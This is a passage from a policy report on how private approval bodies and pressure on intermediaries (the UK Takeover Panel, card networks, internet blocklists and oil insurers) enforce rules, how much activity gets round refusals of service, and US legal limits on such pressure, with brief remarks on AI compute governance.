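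Other dealers in securities needed by law a licence or an exemption from the Board of Trade, a government department, which promised to consider promptly any serious breach that the Panel reported. Figures in the Takeover Panel's *Report on the Year ended 31st March, 1985* (1985) imply that licensed or exempted dealers circulated 175 of that year's 192 offer documents, or 91%. The Panel had no statutory power over bidders, but the firms that bidders relied on could lose their legal permission to deal in securities.

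According to the Takeover Panel's *1982-1983 Report* (1983), the Panel's staff handled 202 published bids that year, up from 121 two years earlier, and advised in detail on another 154 cases. Parties appealed to the full Panel against only two of the staff's rulings, and both appeals failed. This work cost £889,000, or about £2,500 a case.

### An outsider and an insider

The Panel suffered its most public defeat against Jim Raper, a businessman who did not need the City's goodwill. He had been chairman of Saint Piran, which mined tin in Cornwall and Malaysia and built houses in Britain. Under the Code, anyone who acquired more than 30% of a company, alone or with others, had to offer to buy out the remaining shareholders at the highest price he had paid. Raper had received 34% of Saint Piran in 1974 and later told the Panel, through his solicitors, that he had sold enough to fall just below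 the limit.

By 1978 eight companies registered in Hong Kong, Panama, Liberia and Luxembourg held nearly a third of the shares. In early 1979 most of them sold to Gasco, a Hong Kong company that Raper controlled. The Takeover Panel's *Saint Piran Limited* (1980) describes the evidence the Panel used to link these companies to him. Records of stamp duty, a tax on share transfers, showed that some of the shares he claimed to have sold had later moved to Panamanian companies without a change of real owner. One seller's proceeds went to the buyer's parent company. Before a shareholders' meeting, voting forms from a Hong Kong company and a Panamanian one were posted in the same London district on the same day.

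Raper persuaded the Panel to postpone its hearing to a date that suited him, then declined to appear. The Panel concluded that he and his companies held 37% of the shares and had to offer everyone else 85p a share. The Stock Exchange suspended trading in the shares, which probably hurt the other shareholders more than him, because they could no longer sell on the Exchange. Government inspectors investigated, and ministers received a recommendation to have the company wound up, but the Trade Secretary declined. In 1981 Gasco offered 50p and then 60p, and enough shareholders accepted to give Raper control. Buying all the shares that were outside his group in 1979 would have cost him about £1.8 million less at 60p than at 85p.

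In *Farewell St Piran*, a *Spectator* article, Rudd (1981) thought that a reprimand was enough for people who worked in the City regularly, because they would need its services again. A reprimand had no effect on someone who wanted only one company and whose helpers didn't care about the City's opinion either. Such a person had to worry only about the law, which Rudd thought Raper had not broken. A trade minister refused an MP's request to reconsider winding the company up, and added that he had arranged for the inspectors' report to come out quickly, to coincide with the 50p offer (Hansard, 1981).

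Guinness, by contrast, was a large public brewer that expected to go on raising money in London. The Panel found that a Swiss company had acted in concert with Guinness by buying shares in the whisky company Distillers during Guinness's 1986 takeover of it. Guinness fought the ruling and lost in the High Court and the Court of Appeal (Los Angeles Times' *Guinness to Fight Ruling Against Takeover Tactics*). The Panel then ordered Guinness to pay former Distillers shareholders about $140 million, a very large sum for a body without statutory power to demand (Los Angeles Times' *Takeover to Cost Guinness More*). The order came three years after the takeover, too late to affect who owned Distillers.

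### From City rules to statute

The government began to give the Panel legal backing in 1987. The Financial Services Act 1986 required investment firms to be authorised, and a review recommended that their regulators make them cooperate with the Panel's investigations. It also proposed "cold-shoulder" rules, which would bar authorised firms from acting for anyone they had reason to believe would ignore the takeover rules (Hansard (1987)). Under these rules, a bidder could still defy the Panel without breaking the law, but a bank that helped him could face action from its own regulator.

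The Takeover Panel moved fully onto a statutory footing after a European directive on takeovers. Temporary regulations made in 2006 at first gave its Code statutory effect only for bids that the directive covered, mostly those for British companies on the main regulated markets (Takeover Panel's *RS 2005/5* (2006)). The Panel went on regulating other bids as before. The official notes to the *Companies Act 2006* (2006) give compliance with the directive as the reason for a statutory framework and say that the Panel would keep considerable autonomy. The Panel can now require documents, order compensation in certain cases and ask a court to enforce its rulings (Takeover Panel's *2019-2020 Report* (2020)).

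The Panel did not ask a court for such an order until 2017. The case concerned Dave King, a businessman based in South Africa who, with other investors, had bought shares in the company that owned Rangers, the Glasgow football club. Like Raper, he had not made the required offer to the remaining shareholders. This time the Scottish courts ordered him to comply, and he eventually made the offer. Corporate Law and Governance's *UK* (2019) noted the end of the case. So the statute was useful mainly against the rare outsider, while most bidders continued to follow the Panel's rulings for the same reasons as before.

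Cold-shouldering also continues. After the Panel imposed it on two men in 2017, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's financial regulator, explained in its *Statement on Takeover Panel 'Cold-Shouldering'* that no firm it regulated could act for them in a takeover covered by the Code. In another case, the Panel imposed a five-year cold shoulder on Mr Balfour-Lynn, a former chief executive of the property company MWB, alongside a compensation claim of about £32.6 million. According to the decision reproduced by Shares Magazine, he contested only the compensation and did not appeal against the cold shoulder, a sanction that matters little to someone who plans no more takeovers.

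### Speed and expertise

Takeover Panel chairmen often argued that a private body could act faster than the state. One complained in the Panel's *1975-1976 Report* (1976) that statutory machinery tended to be "tediously slow and bureaucratic". The Panel's *Report on the Year Ended 31st March, 1982* (1982) pointed out that the Act governing securities dealers dated from 1958 and mostly reflected events of the early 1930s. The chairmen were defending their own organisation, but the record supports them on routine questions. During Granada's £3.9 billion bid for the hotel group Forte, a remark from the Forte side seemed to break the Code. The Panel contacted Forte's bank immediately, and The Independent expected a retraction the same night, a speed a court would have struggled to match.

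Speed depended on the bank's cooperation. In the Saint Piran case, the ruling came almost a year after the purchases. The owners of the shares were hiding, and the Panel could not force anyone to hand over documents. Private bodies seem to act quickly when the applicant wants an answer and has a reputation to protect, but they are no quicker than a public regulator, and perhaps slower, when someone is concealing the facts.

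The claim to expertise is fairly strong too. The AMA's laboratory could test medicines that journal editors could only read about, and ship surveyors knew far more about hulls than most insurers did. The Panel recognised the limits of its knowledge. In 1985 it rejected checking every takeover document in advance, because an outsider often could not tell whether a statement was misleading without full access to the company's information.

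Expert reviewers still made serious mistakes. From 1941 to 1971, companies advertised diethylstilbestrol, a synthetic oestrogen, to prevent miscarriages. Researchers later found that it caused cancers in the children of women who had taken it. The AMA required its Council's acceptance until 1955, and federal officials reviewed new drugs for safety throughout the period, but neither private nor public review prevented the harm.

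### Incumbents and accountability

All four bodies served the people who ran them. The Production Code is the clearest case of established firms controlling access to the market. The AMA's limits on advertising directly to the public protected patients from quacks but also sent them to doctors, who were the AMA's own members. Shipowners paid the surveyors and helped govern them.

The Panel favoured investors over company managers. In 1985, four of its members represented investment trusts, insurers, pension funds and unit trusts, while the Confederation of British Industry, which represented companies in general, nominated one. *Who Writes the Rules for Hostile Takeovers, and Why?* attributes the content of the British rules largely to the interests of these investors. In the United States, judges made more of the law, and it was more favourable to managers. According to the article, Wall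 Street could not have set up a similar private system, because federal regulation from the 1930s had displaced self-regulation and made it harder for large investors to act together. A private approval body may therefore last only where the state has left room for self-regulation and the body's most powerful members want roughly the same thing.

Outsiders had few ways to challenge these bodies. The cargo owners in the *Nicholas H* case had no contract with the classification society and could not sue it for negligence. A drug company could complain about the AMA's decision, but the AMA owned the journal that published the decision. The Panel was easier to challenge. From 1969 it promised a hearing and an appeal before any censure, and the courts decided in the 1986 *Datafin* case that they could review its rulings.

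The statute did not make the Panel much more answerable to elected politicians. Shortly before the change, the governor of the Bank of England appointed its chairman, deputy chairmen and three independent members, according to the Takeover Panel's *2003–2004 Report* (2004). By 2020 the Panel itself appointed its chairman, deputy chairmen and up to 20 other members, and financial and business institutions appointed 12 more.

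## How much activity gets round a refusal of service?

Leakage is hard to measure because an approval body mostly sees the firms that cooperate with it. The American committees of 1918 and 1951 both had this problem. Researchers have since come closer to measuring leakage by visiting sellers' websites, buying their goods and tracking ships.

Even these methods measure visible activity better than total activity. If a hundred known sellers lose half their customers, some of those customers may have stopped buying, but others may have moved to sellers that nobody is watching. (Counts of AI chips diverted past export controls have the same weakness.)

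### Cigarettes by post

In the early 2000s, hundreds of websites sold cigarettes to Americans, often without collecting state taxes or checking buyers' ages. States had little success pursuing the sellers, many of which operated from tribal lands or abroad. In March 2005 several state attorneys general and the federal Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives reached a voluntary agreement with the main credit card companies and PayPal, which promised to stop processing payments for cigarettes sold online. The large private parcel carriers agreed that October to stop delivering cigarettes to consumers. Neither agreement covered cheques, money orders or the US Postal Service.

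Ribisl, Williams and colleagues (2011), in *Effectiveness of State and Federal Government Agreements*, compared the online cigarette trade before and after the agreements. They searched the web each January for English-language cigarette sellers, and two people independently recorded what each site advertised.

| Sellers advertising | January 2005 | January 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Credit cards or PayPal | 99.2% | 37.4% |
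| Cheques or money orders | 36.4% | 78.3% |
| UPS, FedEx or DHL | 32.2% | 5.6% |
| US Postal Service | 83.5% | 92.7% |
| Number of sellers found | 664 | 762 |

The agreement on deliveries probably had less effect than the one on payments, since most sellers already used the Postal Service. Card payments could have fallen more than the table shows, because some sites may have displayed a card logo but refused the card at checkout.

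Of the sellers found in January 2005, 58% had closed within a year. The annual closure rate had already been rising before the agreements, from 31% to 45%. But new sellers more than replaced those that closed, and the figures imply that about 480 of the 762 sellers in January 2006 were new. The total fell to 497 by January 2007.

The researchers also bought estimates of visits to the 50 sites most popular in January 2005. After adjustment for overall growth in internet use, the average site had about 36,000 visitors a month just before the card agreement, 11,000 just before the delivery agreement and 8,000 by January 2007.

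The agreements very likely caused some of that fall. It was steepest in the months right after card payments stopped, and it affected nearly all the sites, including those that stayed open. But the study sampled sites at the height of their popularity, in a trade where almost half the sellers closed each year, so these 50 would probably have lost visitors anyway. The study also had no traffic figures for the 480 or so new sellers, and no sales figures for any seller. By October 2005 the 50 sites together had lost about 1.25 million monthly visitors. The new sellers would have made up the entire loss if each had attracted 2,600 visitors a month, though they may well have attracted far fewer.

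In 2010 Congress largely banned sending cigarettes by mail through the Prevent All Cigarette Trafficking Act, which also required sellers to check buyers' ages and pay taxes. *Price, convenience, the buying experience, and other motivations for purchasing tobacco* describes the Act as a response to internet sales that had continued despite the voluntary agreements.

### The banks behind spam

Many spam emails advertised medicines, copied software and imitation watches. A seller that lost its web address could replace it within minutes for a few dollars. But most customers paid by card, so the seller also needed an account at a bank in the Visa or MasterCard network.

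Between August and October 2010, researchers collected 968 million web links from spam (Savage 2013, a lecture by one of the team). They bought goods from the shops behind the links, and the bank that had issued their cards helped them identify the banks that received the money. Three banks served the shops behind more than 95% of the spam.

These banks looked like a chokepoint. A seller might need weeks to replace a closed account and could lose hundreds of thousands of dollars that the old bank had held back to cover refunds and fines.

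The companies whose brands the sellers were copying soon made use of this by placing test orders and sending the evidence to the card network, which traced the payments to the sellers' banks. A bank could dispute the complaint. If it didn't, it had to stop such sales or face escalating fines under its contract with the network, according to Krebs on Security (2012). This contractual threat was much like the London Stock Exchange's power to expel a member.

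In *Priceless* (2012), McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues studied how well this worked. Over two years they completed 429 orders from 40 sales programs, the businesses that took payments for many spam-advertised shops. They also obtained records of about 170 complaints. When an account stopped appearing in their purchases, they looked at what happened to their next orders from the same program. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

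| Next orders from the same program | Medicines, no complaint | Medicines, complaint | Software, no complaint | Software, complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid through the same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
| Paid through another bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
| None succeeded | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |
| Accounts that disappeared | 141 | 32 | 44 | 16 |

Complaints clearly drove sellers to other banks, but they did not make medicine sellers more likely to disappear. The share of medicine sellers with no further successful orders was slightly lower after a complaint than without one. Software sellers did disappear more often after a complaint, though the 38% figure represents only six accounts.

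Other evidence supports the result for software. From November 2011 one large software company complained about all the programs selling its products, then pursued each new account they opened. Programs announced that they were closing, and a participant in a Russian-language forum wrote that all of them had. At least two survived by dropping that company's products, since only a brand's owner could complain about copies of it.

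Medicine sellers adapted more successfully, but their methods had drawbacks. In 2010 they described close to 90% of their sales correctly to the card networks. By the last two months of the study they misdescribed almost 70%, which exposed their banks to large penalties. Some demanded identity documents from customers to keep investigators out. One advertiser complained that only about 10% of his orders were then going through.

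These precautions also make the results harder to interpret. A shop that refused a researcher's order may have kept serving ordinary customers, so some apparent closures may not have been real. The researchers paid only with Visa cards, and they could not measure the shops' total sales.

vDOS, a service that knocked websites offline for a fee, turned to Bitcoin after researchers and police disrupted its access to PayPal. *Undermining Cybercrime* (Pandey, Brunt and McCoy, 2017) used a leaked vDOS customer database and found that customers who had used regulated payment methods were unlikely to switch to Bitcoin. This is better evidence of lost sales than a refused test order, although the customers could have gone to one of vDOS's competitors.

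### One blacklist for most British homes

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British self-regulatory body, keeps a list of web pages that it believes contain sexual images of children, and internet providers have blocked these pages voluntarily. In 2008 the IWF claimed that 95% of Britain's residential providers used the list, according to *Wikipedia blocked over concerns of child pornography* (2009), an article in Wikipedia's own newspaper, The Signpost.

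That figure measures coverage and can't be turned into a leakage rate of 5%, because customers of participating providers might still have reached the material by another route. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happened. The IWF's stated aim was to protect customers from "inadvertent exposure" (a phrase Griffin quotes from a news report), so determined users were not its main concern.

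Much more is known about what happened when the IWF blocked too much. On 4 December 2008 somebody reported the Wikipedia article about *Virgin Killer*, a 1976 album by the German band Scorpions whose original sleeve showed a naked girl. The IWF judged the image potentially illegal and put the page on its list, which it updated twice a day. By the next day Wikipedia's administrators had found six providers filtering access to the site (EDRi's *Wikipedia filtered by UK ISPs for cover album picture* (2008)).

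The block covered the article's text as well as the picture. Sue Gardner, executive director of the foundation that runs Wikipedia, objected that the text discussed the image neutrally (IT Pro's *ISPs censor Wikipedia over child porn pic* (2008)). Many British users also could not edit Wikipedia at all for almost a week, according to The Signpost. Some people who tried to view the article saw a notice about the block, but others saw a blank page or a false "page not found" error, so they could not tell whom to complain to.

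On 9 December the IWF took the page off its list because the image was old and widely available (York, *IWF Removes Wikipedia Blacklisting in UK*, 2008). It conceded that its efforts "had the opposite effect" to the one it intended (IT Pro, *IWF does U-turn on Wikipedia porn blacklist*, 2008). The legal news service Out-Law had defended the original decision and called the criticism unfair.

The IWF's wide coverage made the mistake worse. If each provider had judged pages for itself, some would probably not have blocked the article. Because providers used a shared list, one questionable decision affected most of the country within a day or so.

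### Russian oil without Western insurers

The oil price cap differs from the other cases because the law requires intermediaries to enforce it. Since December 2022 the G7 countries, the European Union and their allies have allowed their companies to insure or ship Russian oil bound for other countries only if it sells at or below a set price. An insurer that knowingly ignores the cap breaks the law. But the coalition has no jurisdiction over Russian sellers or their Chinese and Indian customers, and can influence them only by controlling services they need.

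Shipowners normally buy cover for oil spills and other large claims from protection and indemnity clubs, which are mutual insurers. A small group of mostly Western clubs covers most of the world's large ships. Russia and its trading partners avoided these clubs by using a "shadow fleet" of mainly old tankers without Western owners or insurance.

That fleet now carries most of Russia's seaborne oil. The Kyiv-based KSE Institute's *Russian Shadow Fleet Tracker* (2026) put its share in October 2026 at 67%, or 3.6 million of 5.4 million barrels a day. Wickenden's *October 2026 — Monthly analysis of Russian fossil fuel exports and sanctions* (2026) gave 63% for the same month. *Танкеры меняют флаги* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reported S&P Global figures showing that tankers without links to the G7 and its allies carried about 76% of the crude oil. So roughly two-thirds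 of all the oil, and perhaps three-quarters of the crude, moved without Western ships or insurance.

KSE Institute found that 42% of the shadow tankers had Russian insurance, but it is unclear whether a Russian insurer would pay for a large spill in foreign waters.

The share of Russian crude exports carried on Western-linked tankers has tended to fall when prices rise above the cap. It fell from 27% in December 2025 to 20% in March 2026, after prices rose (Lin, 2026, *G7 crude tankers withdraw from Russia with Urals rising above price cap*). Prices dropped below the cap in early July, and that month the share reached its highest level in a year, according to Lin (2026). This suggests the rule influenced many Western firms, but they also had commercial reasons to leave. In October 2026 Greek owners cut their Russian cargoes by more than half, partly because they could earn more elsewhere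 and partly to avoid the danger of attack in the Black Sea.

Cargoes on Western-linked tankers did not necessarily comply with the cap either. Wickenden estimates that seaborne crude earned Russia €352 million a day in October 2026. Dividing that by the 3.7 million barrels a day in S&P Global's data gives about €95 a barrel, more than twice the EU's cap of $44.10. This figure is approximate because the two sources count cargoes differently. Still, unless the Western-linked tankers had exemptions or carried unusually cheap oil, much of their cargo must have sold above the cap. If so, leakage was higher than the shadow fleet's share suggests.

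Changes in the number of *sanctioned* tankers can also mislead, because governments may add ships already in the trade to their lists. The share of Russian crude on sanctioned shadow tankers rose from 44% in October 2025 (Katinas and Raghunandan (2025)) to 65% in November (Raghunandan and Katinas (2025), in *November 2025 — Monthly analysis of Russian fossil fuel exports and sanctions*), while the share on unsanctioned shadow tankers fell from 18% to 7%. Such additions could therefore account for up to half of the rise.

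In the fourth year of the war, Russia's total crude exports, unlike its traffic on Western ships, were still 6% higher than before the invasion, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Despite 2025 drop, Russian oil exports still exceed pre-war levels, report shows* (2026). The cap was meant to reduce Russia's income while keeping its oil on the market, so steady exports alone do not show that it failed. Russia's oil income had fallen below its pre-war level because it was selling at a discount. By October 2026, however, rising world prices had lifted its daily income from seaborne crude to the highest level in records that began in January 2022.

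### Why some found substitutes and others did not

| | Concentration of the service | Speed of substitution | Applicant's profit | Visible activity | Total activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes | A few card networks and carriers | Most sellers took cheques within ten months | Not reported; low prices came from unpaid tax | Visits to leading sites down about 70% | Not measured |
| Spam-advertised goods | Three banks at first, two main card networks | Weeks for a new bank account | About 16% of revenue | Most software programs closed; medicine sellers changed banks | Not measured |
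| Blocked web pages | Nearly all home providers, using one list | Not measured | Often nothing was for sale | Pages unavailable through most providers | Not measured |
| Russian oil | A small group of insurance clubs | Years to assemble a fleet | Very large when prices are high | A quarter to a third still on Western-linked ships | Crude exports above pre-war level |

Counting the intermediaries in use before anyone is refused service can make a chokepoint look narrower than it is. Three banks handled nearly all the spam payments in 2010 because they were convenient. Once those banks came under pressure, sellers tried others, and McCoy and colleagues eventually recorded 30. The card networks were the chokepoint, since few Western customers would pay any other way. The cigarette agreements also included the card networks, but smokers were willing to post a cheque instead.

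How much activity gets round a refusal depends on how quickly service is cut off and how quickly it can be replaced. Suppose a seller needs three weeks to open a new bank account. If each account lasts four weeks before a complaint closes it, the seller can take payments for four weeks in every seven, or 57% of the time. If complaints close each account after a week, the share falls to 25%. This is probably why the software company succeeded by pursuing every new account, while occasional complaints against medicine sellers did not put them out of business. A tanker takes longer to acquire than a bank account, but it can carry oil for years. By October 2025 about 1,150 ships were carrying sanctioned oil worldwide, according to an estimate quoted by S&P Global.

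The applicant's profit determines whether such a substitute is worth paying for. Savage put a spam seller's profit at 16.3% of revenue. Payment firms that accept risky sellers can charge 10% of revenue or more, while an ordinary shop may pay under 2%. A seller that had to pay another 10% of its revenue in fees would lose about 60% of its profit, before counting frozen money and lost orders.

For Russian oil, the cost of getting round a refusal of service was often smaller than the gain from ignoring the price cap. A Suezmax, a common type of large tanker, carries about a million barrels, so each $10 by which the market price exceeds the cap is worth about $10 million per voyage. Because the gain recurred with every cargo, exporters and their partners could pay for a separate fleet, even though it took years to assemble and most of the ships were more than 15 years old.

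## When does pressure on intermediaries break the law?

An approval body can reduce leakage by pressing intermediaries harder, or by getting them all to refuse together. In the United States, constitutional law limits the pressure and antitrust law limits the joint refusal. Most of the constitutional cases rest on the First Amendment, which forbids the government from suppressing speech, so they concern books, advertisements and political campaigns rather than bonds.

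### A commission that could only advise

In 1956, Rhode Island's legislature created a Commission to Encourage Morality in Youth. The commission voted on which publications were unsuitable for readers under 18 and sent distributors notices of the results on official stationery, but it could not ban a book or fine a bookseller. Max Silverstein & Sons, the exclusive wholesaler in most of the state for four New York paperback publishers, received at least 35 of these notices.

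According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Bantam Books, Inc. v. Sullivan* (1963), the notices asked for Silverstein's cooperation or thanked him for it in advance, and usually reminded him of the commission's duty to recommend prosecutions. They also told him that the police had the list. A policeman usually visited soon afterwards to ask what he had done. Silverstein stopped selling the listed titles, which included *Peyton Place*, and collected unsold copies from the shops.

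The state argued that the commission only gave advice, which Silverstein could legally ignore. The Court replied that people "do not lightly disregard public officers' thinly veiled threats" of prosecution, and that the commission's lack of formal power made no difference. The commission listed the publishers' books without first giving them a hearing, and they had no way to have a court review the decision.

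The Supreme Court also saw that a distributor would rarely fight. Silverstein lost only the sales of a few titles, while a publisher could lose its whole investment in a book. The Court therefore let the publishers sue, even though the notices had gone only to distributors. An applicant can challenge this kind of pressure even if every intermediary is willing to comply.

### A sheriff and two card companies

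In June 2015 Tom Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, wrote to Visa and MasterCard asking them to "cease and desist" from letting customers use their cards to buy advertisements on Backpage, a classified-advertising website. He had already sued a similar site, Craigslist, over its adult section and lost. He cited the federal money-laundering statute and asked each company to give him a contact within a week. His office then told Visa that it was about to hold a press conference, and that the tone would depend on whether Visa had cut ties with Backpage. Both companies stopped processing payments for the whole site, including its lawful advertisements.

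A district judge refused to order Dart to stop, but the federal appeals court in Chicago reversed that decision. Posner (2015), in *Backpage.com, LLC v. Dart*, wrote for the court that a sheriff may denounce a website, even in his official capacity, but may not try to silence it by threatening its suppliers with legal action. Dart could not have brought the money-laundering charges himself, but it was enough that he might urge other agencies to do so, and even an empty threat can be unlawful. Visa swore that it had never felt threatened, but Posner gave more weight to a Visa employee's message that the sheriff's hints "could easily be taken for blackmail".

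Posner also explained why such large companies gave in to a county sheriff. Backpage's revenue in 2014 was about $135 million, while Visa and MasterCard together took in more than $22 billion. If the card companies had kept 3% of everything Backpage's customers paid, a generous assumption, they would have earned about $4 million, or 0.02% of their revenue. A lawsuit or bad publicity could easily have cost them more. Posner accepted that they might have resisted if Backpage had supplied a very large part of their income. Some AI developers do supply that large a share of income to the companies that rent them chips.

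### The NRA's insurers

The leading modern case is closer to a voluntary approval regime, because the official regulated the intermediaries and the service they withdrew was insurance. The National Rifle Association (NRA), which campaigns for gun ownership, offered its members insurance that the broker Lockton administered and that Chubb and Lloyd's of London underwrote. The New York Department of Financial Services, which regulated all three companies, investigated Carry Guard in 2017, a policy that covered gun owners even for some criminal shootings. Such cover was illegal in New York, and the NRA had promoted the policy without the required licence.

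In February 2018 a gunman killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida. According to the NRA, the department's head, Maria Vullo, then met executives of Lloyd's and mentioned technical breaches of insurance law in the market. She told them she was less interested in pursuing breaches unrelated to the NRA, as long as Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. Lloyd's agreed to scale back its NRA business.

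In April Vullo wrote to the insurers and banks she regulated, encouraging them to consider the "reputational risks" of dealing with the NRA. She and the state's governor also publicly urged them to cut ties with it, as some companies already had. In May Lloyd's announced that it would stop insuring the NRA. The three companies eventually admitted breaking insurance law and paid fines of several million dollars. They also agreed not to provide any NRA-endorsed insurance program, even a lawful one.

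The U.S. Supreme Court's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024) gives the test for whether this was lawful. A plaintiff must plausibly allege conduct that, in context, the intermediary could reasonably understand as a threat of adverse government action, made in order to punish or suppress speech. The Court looked at the official's authority, at what she communicated, and at how the recipients reacted:

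- Vullo could open investigations, bring civil charges and refer companies for prosecution.
- She offered Lloyd's leniency on unrelated breaches if it dropped gun groups.
- Lloyd's did what she asked.

All nine justices found that the NRA had stated a valid claim. The claim held whether Lloyd's took the offer as a threat or an inducement, and even though Carry Guard was illegal and selling insurance is not itself a form of speech. Vullo could criticise the NRA and punish illegal policies, but if the allegations were true, she had unlawfully used her choice of whom to punish to get the NRA's business partners to abandon it.

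The allegations never went to trial. The case returned to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, which held in July 2025 that Vullo did not have to pay damages. Officials are immune from such claims unless earlier cases had clearly established that their conduct was unlawful. According to *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2025), the earlier cases involved pressure on a speaker, such as a film-maker, or on a business that carried someone else's speech, such as a book distributor or billboard company. None involved an insurer that merely did business with the speaker.

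The Cato Institute's *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* objects that this standard lets officials escape liability for obvious violations because no earlier case had nearly identical facts. In February 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case again and gave no reason (Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court declines to take up NRA free speech case*).

The NRA therefore established the rule but lost its lawsuit. An official who copied Vullo now would have a much weaker claim to immunity, because the 2024 decision settled the law. Immunity also protects officials only from damages, so a court could still order the pressure to end, as the court in Chicago did with Sheriff Dart.

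Regulators still have considerable freedom to carry out ordinary enforcement. The Second Circuit explained that officials accused of punishing a company for its speech can defend themselves by showing that they would have taken the same action anyway. A department that routinely fined insurers for policies like Carry Guard could continue to do so.

### Proving who caused a refusal

During the 2020 election campaign and the Covid pandemic, federal officials frequently pressed Facebook, Twitter and other platforms to act against posts the officials considered false. Two states and five users sued to stop the officials. Lower courts found that some officials had coerced the platforms or encouraged them too strongly, but in June 2024 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that none of the plaintiffs had standing to sue.

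The plaintiffs in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) had difficulty showing causation. The U.S. Supreme Court required a plaintiff to show that a particular official had pressed a particular platform about a topic before that platform restricted the plaintiff's posts on it. But the platforms had their own policies against false information and had begun enforcing them against these users before the officials sent their messages. The plaintiffs also wanted an order against future pressure, but the pressure had largely subsided by 2022, when a plaintiff with one of the strongest cases sued.

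Because the U.S. Supreme Court decided the case on this ground, it did not say whether the officials had gone beyond persuasion. In his *Murthy Dissent* (2024), Justice Samuel Alito focused on a few officials, one platform and one plaintiff, and concluded that the government had coerced Facebook.

This makes informal pressure harder to challenge than an organised approval regime. If a company loses a service after months of private phone calls, it may never learn who prompted the decision. But it has most of the evidence it needs if it receives a dated letter refusing approval and a cloud provider then cites that letter when refusing service. An approval body that gives reasons and keeps records is therefore easier to sue, although it treats applicants more fairly.

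### Operation Choke Point

The First Amendment is little help to a business whose complaint doesn't involve speech. In 2013 the Justice Department began Operation Choke Point, an investigation of banks that handled payments for fraudulent merchants. The department sent subpoenas to more than 50 banks and payment processors, on the theory that a bank was itself breaking the law if it ignored clear signs of fraud. Many of the merchants were online payday lenders, which make small, short-term loans at very high interest. Four Oaks Bank, in North Carolina, settled for $1.2 million in 2014.

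Lenders and their supporters in Congress alleged that the real aim was to drive lawful but unpopular businesses out of the banking system. They cited a 2011 list of high-risk merchants from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many banks. The list included sellers of ammunition and tobacco alongside Ponzi schemes, and the FDIC withdrew it in 2014.

Official reviews in 2015 did not support the broadest allegations. The Justice Department's internal ethics office found that its lawyers had not improperly targeted lawful lenders. The FDIC's inspector general concluded that the FDIC played only a small part in the operation, though its list led some bankers to believe that it disapproved of the businesses named. Both reviews were internal, so critics had some reason to discount them. The Justice Department told Congress in August 2017 that the operation was over.

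Payday lenders sued the bank regulators. Their main surviving claim was that officials had denied them due process by stigmatising them and cutting them off from banks without fair notice and a chance to respond. They settled with the FDIC in 2019 for no money, but the agency acknowledged that some employees had acted inconsistently with its policies. No court gave a final ruling on whether the pressure was lawful.

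The political reaction continued after the operation ended. In August 2025 President Trump ordered bank regulators to remove reputational risk from their guidance to banks. Reputational risk was the reason Vullo had given in her letters. An administration that objects to pressure on banks may find it awkward to put similar pressure on cloud companies, though governments are not always consistent.

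### When competitors refuse together

Antitrust law generally lets a company choose its own customers, with some exceptions for monopolists. Competitors that agree to refuse the same customer are much more likely to break the law. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a company injured by one can sue for three times its losses.

In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), a guild of dress designers and textile makers had agreed not to sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs. Its members sold more than 60% of women's garments in the higher wholesale price range, and about 12,000 retailers had signed agreements to cooperate with it. The guild employed inspectors and held its own hearings. The Supreme Court compared it to "an extra-governmental agency," upheld the FTC's order against it, and ruled that it could not defend itself by proving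 that copying was harmful.

*Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961) involved an approval body in almost the sense used here. The American Gas Association, whose members included gas utilities and makers of gas equipment, tested burners and gave its seal of approval to those that passed. Radiant Burners submitted its burner twice, and it failed both times. The company alleged that its competitors influenced the tests and that utilities refused to supply gas to anyone using an unapproved burner, so customers could not use its burners. The Court held that these allegations, if true, described an illegal boycott, even though the loss of one small manufacturer would hardly affect the national market.

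In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had ordered its members to disconnect their private wires to Harold Silver, a securities dealer in Dallas, and would not tell him why. The Court accepted that the exchange's role under federal law in supervising its members might justify some refusals to deal that would otherwise be illegal, but held that this role could not justify cutting Silver off without notice, an explanation or a hearing.

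Judges have since become more willing to weigh a joint refusal's benefits against its harm to competition. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), a buying cooperative had expelled a member without a hearing. The Supreme Court held that the expulsion could be condemned automatically only if the member showed that the cooperative had market power or controlled something competitors needed. Courts will therefore assess a small buying club's refusal case by case, but they may not do the same for a group that controls access to something its competitors need.

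Safety is a hard defence to make in these cases. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court refused to consider a defence that competition itself was dangerous. That ruling is a problem for AI developers that want to slow down together because racing makes them careless. But the engineers had banned a whole form of competition, and in *Allied Tube* (1988) the Court recognised that private safety standards can benefit competition if experts set them on the merits and procedures keep interested companies from biasing the result.

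Encouragement from officials does not make an illegal agreement lawful. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about their program to raise petrol prices. The Court said tacit approval gave no immunity, because Congress had set out how companies could obtain immunity.

### An exemption for voluntary agreements

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act offers a formal exemption. It developed from the provision that let lenders cooperate to restrain credit in 1951 and, unlike most of the Act, has no expiry date.

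The government must first find that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence or preparedness. It then consults companies and develops a voluntary agreement with them. Officials must attend the meetings and keep a record. The Attorney General, after consulting the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, must find that the agreement's purpose could not reasonably be achieved with less harm to competition. An agreement normally lasts up to five years and can be renewed.

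A company that follows the agreement then has a defence against antitrust suits, though it has to prove that it kept to the terms. It loses the defence if the plaintiff shows that the company acted in order to violate antitrust law. The section may also protect a company that breaks a contract in an emergency because of the agreement. That could matter to a cloud provider that had promised computing to a developer.

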